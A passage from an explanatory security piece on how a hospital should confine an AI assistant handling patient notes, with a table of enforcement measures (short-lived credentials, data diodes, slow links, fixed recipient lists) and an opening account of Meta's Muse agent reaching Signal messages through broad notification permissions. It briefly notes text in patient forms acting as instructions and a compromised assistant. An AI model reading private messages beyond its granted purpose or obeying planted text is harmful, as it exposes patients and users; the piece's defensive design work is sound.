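Meta replied that Muse could reach other apps only through permissions that users had explicitly granted, and that the agent had made up some of what employees reported. The first point may be true without answering the complaint, because someone who lets an app see notifications during setup may not realise that these include private messages. The problem was an overly broad permission rather than a break in Signal's encryption or in any chip.

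Signal responded with an update that restricts AI agents on phones. Klosowski (2026), in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, calls it a useful new barrier and notes that it is on by default. The barrier is software and depends on the phone's operating system to enforce it.

### The hospital's design

The hospital can now assign responsibility for each decision. It rents an encrypted machine for the model and keeps the notes server, key service and billing store in its own building. It trains the model on clinical guidelines but never on patients' notes.

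The rented machine should not hold the key to all the notes, as it did in the earlier design, because a malicious package inside it could read every one. The key service should instead give an attested machine a short-lived credential for the notes server, which checks the nurse's token and sends only the passages she may read. A compromised assistant then gets only those passages. The hospital can also cut the machine off by refusing its next request, without encrypting everything again.

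| Decision | Who or what enforces it | Reason | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| May this nurse read this note? | Software on the notes server | Patients and staff move every day | A wrong directory entry or a stolen token |
| May this machine receive notes? | The chip supplies evidence, and the hospital's key service decides | The cloud company's administrator controls neither | A forged report or a careless list of approved software |
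| May the assistant reach the billing store? | Hardware, by having no connection | The answer is always no | A forgotten link |
| How fast may notes leave the building? | Hardware, by a slow link | Normal questions need little data | One patient's file still gets out quickly |
| May anyone edit the logs afterwards? | Hardware, by a data diode to a separate machine | Nothing ever needs to come back | False entries at the source |
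| May text in a patient's form choose an action? | Software outside the model | A circuit can't tell an instruction from a symptom | A false date or dose that passes the checks |
| Who may receive a message? | Software with a fixed list of recipients | It depends on the patient and the purpose | The right recipient gets the wrong patient's details |
| May a nurse override a refusal? | Software, with a person reviewing it later | A circuit can't recognise an emergency | Misuse that comes to light too late |
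| May other apps read her screen? | The operating system of a device the hospital manages | She has to see readable text | A permission someone granted for another purpose |

The slow link adds little delay to ordinary requests. Ten passages of 200 words come to about 96,000 bits, which take about a tenth of a second to arrive at one megabit per second. Copying every patient's file would still take days, and the separate log machine should record many unusual requests in that time.

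The identity system and the notes server should have different administrators if the hospital can afford it, because anyone who administers both could give themselves access to any note.

Most of these measures are inexpensive. A technician can disconnect the billing store in an afternoon, and a list of permitted recipients is a short file. The encrypted machine, however, has ongoing costs because it needs spare capacity, prompt firmware updates and staff who can work without their usual tools. A hospital whose model fits on one GPU could instead buy a server and lock it in its own building. There would be no cloud administrator to keep out, but the hospital's own administrator could read the machine's memory, and the hospital would have to repair the server itself.
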